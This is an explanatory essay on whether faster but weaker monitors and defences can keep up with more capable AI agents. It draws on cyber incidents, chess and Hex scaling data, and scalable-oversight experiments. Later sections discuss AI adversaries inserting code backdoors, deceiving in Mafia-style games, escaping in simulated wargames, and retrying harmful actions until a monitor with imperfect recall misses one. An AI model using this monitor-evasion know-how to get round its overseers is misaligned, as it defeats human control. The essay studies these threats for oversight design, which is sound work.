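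Language models are slow enough that a simple automatic defence is already faster than an AI agent that has to think about its next step. A firewall rule, for example, takes far less than a second to apply. Making the defence even faster would therefore add little. Unlike a worm, an agent can choose another approach when the first one fails, and Hutchins says less about this ability.

Another part of the argument soon became outdated. Hutchins wrote on September 3 that most attackers were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet", but by November 24 the NCSC had described incidents across several sectors in which attackers used AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's findings at length and adds that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using one such tool.

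On the main question, though, the NCSC largely agrees with Hutchins. It found that the agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and had no capability that a typical attacker would lack without them. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

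The NCSC has no product to sell, so it is a more credible source than most in this dispute. However, it can only describe attacks that someone noticed, and those are more likely to be noisy ones. It also updated its assessment of what AI can do a week later, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the designers had not planted a flaw in that test for the models to find. Next year's attacks may therefore not fit the description "nothing new", even though it was fair for the autumn's.

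In the expected-loss model, preventing attacks can reduce losses more than stopping them faster. In the model's invented starting case, each attack causes an average loss of 36, and an instant stop reduces this to 20. If good practice makes nine in ten attacks fail at the outset, the average loss falls to 3.6, even with the original slow monitor.

AI agents weaken that calculation in one respect. Suppose a network has ten places where an intruder might get in, and its owners secure nine. An intruder who tries only two places at random has a 20% chance of finding the unsecured one. An agent that tries all ten will find it every time. When attackers can search thoroughly with little effort, securing most of the openings may prevent far fewer than most of the attacks, so defenders have to be thorough too.

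Errors are also a bigger problem for automated defence than for automated attack. An attacking agent that fails nine times out of ten can try again, but a defending agent that is wrong one time in ten disrupts its owner's work with each error. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, though they can still do much with it. According to Martin, David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, has said that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

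The NCSC is nonetheless planning a national AI-powered defence system. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a plan in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would respond to threats in real time, while each organisation kept control of its own agents. The plan calls for AI that is reliable and can explain its actions, which is roughly what Chismon finds missing today.

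Current evidence supports automating steps that are easy to reverse, such as revoking a session or isolating an ordinary laptop. It gives much less support to the claim that defenders mainly lack speed. *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026) reports that even Steve Wallin of IBM, which sells security services, concludes that the speed of AI attacks makes prevention and recovery more urgent.

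### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can also use speed to find and repair weaknesses before an attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they could count how many the systems missed.

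By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems examined about 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They found more than three quarters of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and patched over 60%, up from 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

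These totals combine seven systems, so an organisation that used only one of them would have found less. The task also suits automation because a system can demonstrate a flaw by making the program fail, then check whether the same input still causes a failure after the repair. As with Sha's test for a sorted list, checking the result is much easier than producing it. The check does not prove that the repair is right in every other situation, but people have time to review it before anyone uses the repaired program.

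By autumn 2026 such work was routine and done on a much larger scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports Horne's view that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

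A patch protects a system only once it is installed, and installing many patches takes a lot of work. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) tells organisations to get ready for a flood of fixes to problems that have built up over decades. Publishing a fix also alerts attackers to the flaw. According to KBY Technologies, the agency has advised organisations since 1 December to install patches within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet. If outsiders cannot reach a machine, its owner has more time to test a patch before installing it.

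### The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Testing suffers when updates have to go out quickly. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, which also measures breakout times, sent an update to its detection software on Windows computers. The update was a small file of settings, with no new program code, meant to help the software recognise a newly observed kind of attack. CrowdStrike sent such files to all its customers at once to protect them quickly. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but not these files.

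CrowdStrike investigated and found that the new settings used 21 pieces of input, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The program failed when it tried to read the missing one. Because the software runs in the innermost part of Windows, where it can monitor everything and act quickly, its failure crashed the whole computer. An automatic checker should have caught the error before CrowdStrike released the file, but the checker also had a fault.

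CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, an average of about 109,000 for every minute the file was available. That one-minute average is higher than the known total for the whole Slammer outbreak. Seventy-eight minutes is a respectable time for people to notice a fault, find its cause and reverse it, but automated systems had delivered the update to customers much faster than that.

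Repair took much longer because many of the computers crashed whenever they started. They could not download the correction, so technicians had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. On July 25, six days after the update, CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the affected software was running again. The share reached about 99% on July 29. The outage affected airlines, hospitals and banks, among others, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

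The incident had the same effect as wrongly isolating millions of machines, though it was not a false stop in the usual sense. An important difference is that a security team can reconnect an isolated machine remotely. The incident also shows that the harm a fast monitor can do depends on how many machines it can affect before someone notices a mistake.

Sending the file to 1% of the machines first and waiting an hour would have limited the damage to about 85,000 computers. The other 99% would have gone without the new settings for that hour. Such a delay usually adds little risk, because the settings described a general method of attack that most customers were not facing that morning. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when they receive these files.

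The same precaution would suit automatic responses to intruders. An organisation could let its software isolate up to, say, 20 machines an hour and require a person's approval for any more. This limit would slow the defence if an attack reached hundreds of machines at once, so the right number depends on whether a fast intruder or an error in the organisation's own software is the greater risk.

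## Games and search: how much thinking time makes up for skill

Hacking tools tend to become faster and more capable at the same time, so it is hard to tell from intrusions how far speed can make up for less skill. Games are better suited to the question because an experimenter can give one player more time without changing its skill, then measure how much better it plays.

### Converting skill into time

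Chess players and chess programs (usually called engines) have Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo. If the gap between two ratings is *g*, the weaker side's expected score is

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^(*g*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The weaker side can expect about 24% with a 200-point gap and about 9% with a 400-point gap. The second figure matches the ten-to-one odds given in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*.

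If each doubling of thinking time adds *k* points, the weaker side needs *g*/*k* doublings to close a gap of *g* points, or 2^(*g*/*k*) times as much time. At 50 points per doubling, closing a 400-point gap takes 8 doublings, or 256 times as much time.

| Points per doubling *k* | Time needed to close 400 points | Time needed to close 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 times | 100 times |
| 100 | 16 times | 1,000 times |
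| 50 | 256 times | 1 million times |
| 25 | 65,536 times | 1 trillion times |

Halving *k* squares the time needed, so whether a fast monitor could make up for a given gap depends heavily on *k*.

### What a doubling is worth in chess

*Time odds matches* (2021), from a chess programmer's site, covers 35,750 games run on ordinary computers. In most, an engine played a copy of itself that had more time. The table gives the points gained from each doubling of time for five of the eleven engines.

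| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 112 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 154 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 297 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 386 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 471 |

The gain from extra thinking time usually shrinks as an engine gets more of it, and strong engines gain less than weak ones. A weak monitor might therefore gain a lot from extra time. Speeding up the monitor and slowing down the watched system are not equally useful, even when both raise the thinking-time ratio by the same factor. Fruit gains 471 points from sixteen times the thinking time, but Stockfish 14 loses only 112 when its time is cut by the same factor.

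Slowing a strong chess engine weakens it more when it is already short of time. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeatedly halved the computation available to Stockfish 8, which started with about 17 million positions per move. The first six halvings, a 64-fold slowdown, lowered its rating by 272 points, and the next six lowered it by another 1,127. If AI agents behave like this, a modest slowdown of a very capable one may achieve little.

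Part of the shrinking gain comes from draws. Top engines now draw most of their games against each other, which keeps the Elo difference small even when one side is clearly better. In one small test in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches*, the side with ten times the time won 3 games, lost none and drew 37, a difference of only about 26 Elo points. Adam Hair found in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the gain per doubling falls much less when draws are left out. Draws may therefore be as much the reason as any smaller benefit from extra thinking time when top engines gain almost nothing from double the speed, as Blass (2026) remarks in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*.

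A better measure is how much extra time the weaker engine needs to score 50%, because this doesn't depend on how one defines Elo. *Useful data*, from the Stockfish project's wiki, gives this figure for two versions of the engine. At equal speed, Stockfish 14 trailed Stockfish 17 by about 165 points, both in games with 10 seconds a side and in games with 60 seconds (plus a little for each move). In the 10-second games, it needed about six times as much time to catch up. In the 60-second games, it was still 46 points behind with eight times as much time, and would need an estimated 16 times as much, according to the wiki. Draws can't explain that difference, so extra time does seem to become a poorer substitute for skill when both sides already have plenty of time.

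When the gap in skill is larger, even a very large time advantage can fail to close it. In spring 2026, Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* gave Houdini 6, a leading chess engine of the 2010s, 15 minutes a game against 9 seconds for Stockfish 18. Houdini won 10 games, drew 49 and lost 41, a deficit of about 110 Elo points. Stockfish evaluates positions with a neural network, while Houdini uses hand-written rules, and searching further ahead did not fully make up for its less accurate evaluations. But against a field of 20 modern engines, Houdini scored 49.6% after 320 games with the same hundredfold advantage. This was a hobbyist's test on a home computer, and another forum member guessed that a further factor of 100 would let Houdini beat Stockfish too.

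Adding processors also works fairly well in chess. According to *Useful data*, an older version of Stockfish gained 218 points from eight times as much thinking time and 179 from eight processor threads. But many of a monitor's tasks may be harder to divide among processors than a chess search.

### Human players

People gain more from doubling their thinking time than the best engines do. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, rates the quality of human moves by comparing them with an engine's analysis. A standard game allows each player about 150 minutes for 60 moves, a common form of rapid chess 25 minutes, and blitz 5. Compared with standard chess, Regan measured a loss of 240 rating points in rapid and 575 in blitz, each give or take 25. Each doubling of time therefore adds about 144 points between blitz and rapid and about 93 between rapid and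 standard, so as with engines, the gain shrinks as thinking time increases.

On Regan's scale, a good club player is rated 1600 and a contender for the world championship 2800. If each doubling of thinking time added 93 points, the club player would need nearly 8,000 times as much time as the contender to play equally well, or about two years for a single game. In practice it would probably take longer, if it were possible at all, because the gain per doubling would keep shrinking.

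*Fair time handicaps* used the results of real games to estimate how much weaker chess players become with less time. The chess site Lichess lets tournament players halve their own clock before a game, and the paper analyzed tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player had done so. Halving the clock lowered that player's performance by 155 rating points in five-minute games, 168 in three-minute games and 293 in one-minute games. Players who choose to do this may be unusually good at fast chess, in which case the drop for players in general is larger.

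The author then used the estimates to set time handicaps for five friends. In one pairing, a player rated 2217 had about one minute and an opponent rated 1969 had four, and both gained two seconds per move. Over the tournament, the higher-rated players scored 10½ out of 20. Twenty games are too few to confirm the estimates, but the handicaps seem to have been about right for rating gaps of this size.

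Comparing quick decisions with slow ones can make it look as if thinking longer leads to worse decisions. Regan found that players rated 2000 to 2200 performed at about 2860 on moves that took them 30 seconds or less, and at about 1460 on moves that took five to ten minutes. This is probably because people think longest about the positions they find hardest, not because the extra time made them play worse. A monitor's logs could show the same pattern, and its operators would be wrong to conclude that they should give it less time.

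### Training and search in Hex

Chess engines differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of computation, Andy Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, 2021). The networks differed in size and training time, but all learned by playing against themselves, using a method called AlphaZero.

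Ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, until the networks approached perfect play. A network with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time.

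In that contest, more draws can make up for any disadvantage because both players draw from the same range. A quality advantage could change this. Suppose the stronger player draws ten numbers between 0 and 1, but the weaker player's numbers never exceed 0.9. Even if the weaker player were fast enough to make unlimited draws, it would win only when all ten of the stronger player's numbers were below 0.9, which happens about 35% of the time. If the stronger player draws twenty numbers, this falls to 12%.

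AlphaZero networks also search through possible continuations before each move, so Jones could test whether more search makes up for less training. Each tenfold increase in training replaced about a 15-fold increase in search. By this rule, a network with a tenth of its opponent's training would need about 15 times the search to play equally well, and one with a hundredth would need about 225 times. Jones tested searches of 1 to 512 positions, a range that could offset at most about a 200-fold difference in training. Each network's gains also levelled off as its search grew.

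*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found a similar relationship between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. Their *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) says that the relationship may not hold for chess or Go, which are much larger games. Jones's largest board was only 9 by 9, small enough for the best networks to play almost perfectly.

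The size of the game also limits how large a skill gap can be. In Jones's experiments, the gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points with each step up in board size. A monitor's designers may be able to use this by limiting what the agent can do. An agent that can only read files and propose edits has fewer possible moves than one with full network access, and so has less room to outplay its monitor.

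If strength rises with the logarithm of computation, a monitor's computation must grow along with that of the system it watches. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when one developer's computation grows faster than another's for a long time. The gap between them keeps growing on a measure that rises with the logarithm of computation, as Elo did in Hex, but eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test.

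Recall cannot exceed 100%, so on a fixed list of harmful acts a cheap monitor should eventually do nearly as well as an expensive one. However, a capable opponent can keep adding new acts to the list. Fogelson and colleagues also note that each instance of misaligned behaviour may do more harm as models become more capable. In the expected-loss model, the harm per instance, *D*, could then rise faster than the missed share, 1 − *r*, falls.

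### StarCraft II: a game that does not wait

A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, so time odds in chess measure the value of thinking time. But in StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and send out armies in real time, so a player who thinks for too long may lose their base.

Lester Leong used this game to test how a language model performs when slowed down, as a first step towards a proposal for supervising very capable AI. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old at the time. It received summaries of the game, reasoned about them in text and returned a list of orders. Leong slowed the model by delaying its replies, which did not change the quality of its reasoning.

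Thinking time affected the results even before Leong added any delay. The researchers who built the text version of the game had paused it while the model was thinking, and the model won 11 of 20 games against the built-in opponent at level 5. When Leong let the game keep running while the model thought, the model won none. Leong therefore switched to level 1, the easiest opponent, and added delays in multiples of 6.153 seconds, the model's average time per decision.

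| Slowdown | Seconds per decision | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 | 0 |

A simple rule-based program beat a language model that could reason about strategy, once the model was slow enough. The fall from ten wins to none is far too large to be chance. It is much less certain how slow the model must be before it begins to fail, because each setting had only ten games. Seven wins out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true win rate from about 35% to 93%.

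Leong thought the model reasoned well throughout and lost only because it reacted too late, but the published log gives some reason to doubt this. Almost 14 minutes into one game, the model had more than 12,000 unspent minerals, a single building for training soldiers and an army of workers, and it described this as the early game. Slow reactions could explain the unspent minerals but are unlikely to explain that description. A reader also noticed that the software rejected one kind of building for a reason that doesn't exist in the real game. Leong agreed that this looked like a fault but expected it to make little difference because it affected every setting.

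The most serious objection in the comments was that the model had never learned to play at these speeds. A player who expects to act only every 30 seconds would build automatic defences and focus more on the economy and long-term strategy. The slowed model kept playing as though it were fast, so its results understate what a slowed agent could do. The commenter pointed out that this error is dangerous in a safety argument because it makes slowed agents look safer than they are. They suggested training agents from scratch at many different speed ratios in a much simpler game, such as Pong, and measuring how Elo changes with the ratio.

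Leong replied that this may be true of models whose ability comes mainly from training, but perhaps not of later models that reason at length before they act. Such a model might work out that it was too slow and change its strategy. That is plausible, but it supports the commenter's warning. If a better reasoner can adapt to being slow, we can infer little from GPT-3.5's collapse at 400% about how much we would have to slow a more capable model.

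The experiment also measured combat, which is a different task from supervision. The built-in opponent won by destroying buildings and never had to judge whether an innocent-looking order was part of a harmful plan, so the results bear on reaction time but don't test recall. For reaction time, the comparison between the paused and the running game may be more useful than the slowdown table. With the game paused, the model was competitive against a level 5 opponent that it could not beat at all in real time, which fits the earlier point that a slow monitor needs the watched system to wait for it.

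### Many attempts and an imperfect checker

A fast, weak language model can also use its speed to try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

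A model that makes many attempts at a problem still needs a way to pick out the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) collected 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. On many problems, the models found the correct answer so rarely that choosing the most common answer would miss it. Where a proof checker is available, a weak model can keep trying until a proof passes, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. Software tests are less thorough, so a faulty program may pass them.

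Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such errors put a ceiling on what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

*p* / (*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

If a model is right half the time, 98% of the answers that pass the checker are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, 34% are. This share does not depend on the number of attempts, so even if the weak model tries a million times, about two thirds of the answers that pass will still be wrong.

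Stroebl and colleagues measured this on two collections of programming tasks. They had models write programs until one passed the ordinary tests, then ran more thorough hidden tests on it. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models.

When a wrong answer that passed did some harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation cost nothing, and sometimes it was zero. This is because a model solves the easy tasks within the first few attempts. The remaining tasks are harder, so an answer that passes later is more likely to be wrong. The models in this study are old, but the ceiling comes from the checker's errors, so it would apply to newer models too and would rise with a better checker.

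When there is no good checker, the model itself has to make fewer mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training computation, assuming a widely used scaling law for language models.

A fast monitor can therefore benefit from many attempts when it can verify what it is looking for. It might run a suspicious program on a copy of the system with hundreds of different inputs and check whether any of them causes the program to delete files. One such input is enough to justify blocking the program, just as the systems in DARPA's competition could prove a flaw by making the software fail. Asking the same model a hundred times whether an email is manipulative is much less useful, because its answers are likely to share the same mistakes.

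The watched system may also have many attempts, and then the monitor is the imperfect checker. With OpenAI's reviewer at its recall of 90.3%, an agent needs seven independent attempts for a better than even chance of getting a harmful action through. If the recall were 99%, it would need 69. Limiting the number of attempts also helps. At the original recall, shutting the agent down after three refusals reduces its chance from 51% over seven attempts to 26%, without making the monitor faster or more intelligent.

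## Oversight games: weaker language models set against stronger ones

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the method behind chess ratings to measure how well one language model supervises another. It applies the method to 14 models and four games, each of which sets a monitor against an adversary instructed to defeat it. Neither side acts faster than the other, so the results show how much a capability gap hurts a monitor that has no speed advantage to compensate.

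### Two ratings for each model

In each game, Engels and colleagues paired every model as monitor with every model as adversary and recorded how often the monitor won, except that one model was unavailable for one game and another kept refusing to play a different one. They used these win rates to calculate separate Elo ratings for each model as monitor and as adversary, because a model that is good at catching others may be poor at avoiding being caught.

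They then compared these ratings with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The Arena ratings ran from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for the version of ChatGPT-4o available in early 2025.

The link between the two kinds of rating is a line with a flat stretch at each end. If *g* is a model's general rating, its skill *s* in one role of one game is

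*s* = *s*₁, if *g* is below *g*₁

*s* = *s*₁ + *m*(*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂

*s* = *s*₂, if *g* is above *g*₂

Below *g*₁, a model is too weak to play the game properly, and a little more general ability doesn't help. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds *m* points of skill at the game. Above *g*₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows.

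All three stretches appeared in a simple test game that the models wrote programs to play. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The weakest models' programs were about equally bad, middling models' programs improved steadily with general ability, and the improvement stopped once models found the winning strategy.

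### Four games at a 400-point gap

In Mafia, five villagers act as monitors. Another player is secretly the Mafia and eliminates one villager each night. The villagers discuss and vote on who that player is.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the monitor judges which answer is right.

In Backdoor Code, the adversary adds a hidden fault to a program that must still pass its ordinary tests. The monitor reads the program and decides whether it contains such a fault.

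Wargames is a story about a fictional company's AI, which tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates five simulated months and then decides whether the AI escaped.

| Game | Monitors' skill as general ability rises | Adversaries' skill as general ability rises | Estimated monitor success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than adversaries' | Rises | 13.5% |
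| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly, from a higher start | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays nearly level | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues extrapolated these success rates by extending the fitted lines to a gap of 400 points, since the widest gap between any two of the models was 274. They assumed that the lines would not plateau, and they let the monitor split the gap into whatever number of steps gave the best result, a method explained below.

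The monitor's success rate in Debate, 51.7%, is far higher than in the other three games but barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. A monitor playing the other games at random would almost never win, so the lower rates there may reflect more skill.

Engels and colleagues compare their figures with the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. American nuclear reactors, for example, must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. The monitor comes nowhere near such a standard in any of the four games.

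### Why the game matters as much as the gap

If both sides gain 100 points of general ability, the gap between them stays the same, but the monitor's margin in the game changes by 100 times the difference between the two slopes. As models improve, supervision across a fixed gap should therefore get easier in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the monitors' line is steeper, and harder in Backdoor Code.

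In Wargames, the adversaries' line is nearly flat, so a monitor would do almost as badly against an adversary of its own general capability. Most of the 90% failure rate would then come from the difficulty of the game, as the narrating model judged it, and only a little from the capability gap. But it is somewhat uncertain how flat the line is. Engels, Baek and Kantamneni's blog post on an earlier version of the work, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes both sides as improving in Wargames, with a much cleaner trend for the monitors.

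The figure for Backdoor Code depends heavily on the extended line. In the games actually played, even the strongest adversaries won no more than about half the time against the weakest monitors. When Engels and colleagues looked into why the adversaries' line was so steep, they found that more capable models were more likely to write a working backdoor, but that those backdoors were no harder for monitors to detect. Once models can write working code nearly every time, that source of improvement runs out and the line should flatten. The 10.0% may therefore be too pessimistic, unless models beyond the tested range also become better at concealment.

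A plateau can help either side. Once the monitor has reached one, replacing it with a more intelligent model achieves nothing. The adversary's extra ability stops being a threat in that game if the adversary has reached a plateau, as with the driver who approaches a wall and controls only the accelerator.

Engels and colleagues therefore advise designers to look for games in which monitors start ahead and improve quickly while adversaries improve slowly. This is sensible advice for arranging an AI's work, but an adversary outside an experiment may be able to choose the game.

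### Nested oversight

A large gap can also be split into smaller ones. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the second model counts as trusted and oversees a third, and so on up to the target. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the monitor's chance of winning that step, which the Elo formula gives from the two models' ratings in the game.

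Suppose the target is 400 points above the first monitor in general ability, and each of those points is worth one point of skill in either role. Suppose also that a monitor has a 400-point advantage over an adversary of equal general ability. If the first monitor faces the target directly, its advantage and the target's extra ability cancel out, and the monitor wins 50% of the time.

With an intermediate model halfway between the first monitor and the target, the monitor faces an adversary only 200 points above it. The monitor keeps a net 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time. The intermediate model then faces the target with the same advantage and chance of winning. Both steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%.

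If the game favours neither side, however, adding an intermediate model lowers the monitor's chance of success. The monitor has a 9.1% chance against the target directly. With an intermediate model, two steps must both succeed, and each has a 24% chance, so the overall chance is only 5.8%.

| Number of steps | Game favours monitors by 400 points | Game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
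| 2 | 58% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 56% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52% | 1.7% |

Each additional step of nesting makes the individual contests easier but adds another chance to fail. In the favourable game, two steps are best for a 400-point gap. For a 1,200-point gap in the same game, using six steps instead of one would raise the success rate from 1% to 19%.

Engels and colleagues prove that, when both slopes equal one, a single step is best if the game favours neither side, and the best number of steps approaches one per 174 points of general gap as the game becomes very easy for monitors. In three of their four games, larger gaps called for more steps. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and one step was best beyond it, because the adversaries' steep line eventually overtakes the monitors'.

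According to the blog post, the chance of success in these games falls close to zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points. In the final paper, Debate is an exception because a judge can always guess.

The product formula assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not be, and that errors could build up or partly cancel. They measured only single steps, not chains of them.

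A larger assumption is that winning a step makes the overseen model trustworthy enough to take over as monitor. Catching an adversary's backdoor isn't enough, because somebody would still have to retrain the model using the monitor's findings and then show that the retraining had worked. None of the four games includes this stage.

In a different arrangement, each judge reviews the previous judge's verdict. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only what the previous one passes on, later judges have no more information than the first. Nested oversight avoids this limit as long as each new monitor examines the next model directly.

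### Limitations and later tests

Engels and colleagues point out several ways in which the games differ from real supervision. They told models to be deceptive. Training them to deceive would have been more realistic but was impossible for models whose weights are not public. People could often spot the backdoors easily. A model that plans an escape in a story might be unable to carry it out. In Debate, the two sides argued honestly against each other, but more advanced debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge. In AI control experiments, including one that Xu (2026) cites in *The Oversight Gap*, trusted but weaker monitors have caught a useful share of harmful actions, but not all.

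Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study with newer models, but several later experiments bear on parts of it.

The judges' ratings in Debate count every correct verdict, including those a judge would have reached without hearing any arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the arguments by asking judges for an answer before and after each debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic, improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy.

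The weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance, and a small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 evidently knew most of the answers already. Some of the improvement in judge performance that Engels and colleagues found may likewise come from better general knowledge, which would not help on a question only the stronger model can answer.

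In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a judge decide whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct. They then added a critic as strong as the model that wrote the solution. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims. In one of these pairings, the critic could solve 62.5% of the logic problems alone and the judge 12.5%. A weak monitor can therefore benefit from a large gap in quality when the stronger model is helping it. But this critic was free to agree with the solution and wasn't told to mislead the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how the judge would do against an opponent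 as strong as the critic. The conditions for success are also tentative because the experiment included only five pairings.

The results for Mafia are the most disputed. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated 18 models over 2,054 rounds of Among Us, a similar game in which two impostors hide among five crew members. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better than others at deceiving but about the same at detecting deception. Engels and colleagues found the opposite in Mafia, where monitors gained more from general ability than adversaries did. That study's 14 models included no reasoning models, so its result may not extend to the kind of model now in use. The games also differ, since the crew in Among Us can win by finishing tasks without catching anyone.

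Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, cast doubt on the idea that one number for general ability predicts how well a model detects deception. They ran 14,000 games of a four-player Mafia with ten models. A villager has to decide whether to believe the Mafia player or a detective who knows the truth. If *p* is the Mafia's chance of winning, they found that

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*)

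fits the results well. Here *m* is the Mafia player's skill at deceiving, *d* the detective's skill at passing on the truth, and *v* the villager's ability to tell the difference. If *v* is zero, the villager votes at random, however good the detective is. The small model Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time as the villager. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model when Anthropic released it, managed 50.6% and ranked below two models with only seven or eight billion parameters.

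Xu obtained a similar result in a task closer to ordinary monitoring. An assistant tells a customer a stored personal detail, and the monitor must decide whether the detail came from another customer's record. In the easiest version, the leaked detail is of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program catches every such leak, but nine language models averaged about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The more capable models did not do noticeably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability.

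When Xu told the models to check whether the detail was the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. For this task, giving the monitor a clear instruction may be an easier improvement than using a more intelligent one.

### Where time would enter the model

Engels and colleagues' model has no variable for a monitor's speed, so it can't be used to predict whether a faster monitor would do better. In all four games, play stops until the monitor responds, just as an AI has to wait when a monitor must approve its actions first. Each monitor has one fixed rating, measured with whatever amount of thinking the experiment allowed.

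It does include the interval between rounds of oversight. If nested oversight has to succeed at regular intervals and a single failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control shrinks with every round. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of keeping control falls below half by the seventh round. Holding rounds less often would make control last longer, but this has nothing to do with how fast the monitor works.

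A faster monitor could use its extra thinking time to raise its rating. A 10% success rate corresponds to a deficit of about 380 rating points. If each doubling of thinking time added 50 points, as in some of the chess results, the monitor would need about 200 times the thinking time to close that gap. But nobody has measured how much a doubling adds in these games, and it could be much less.

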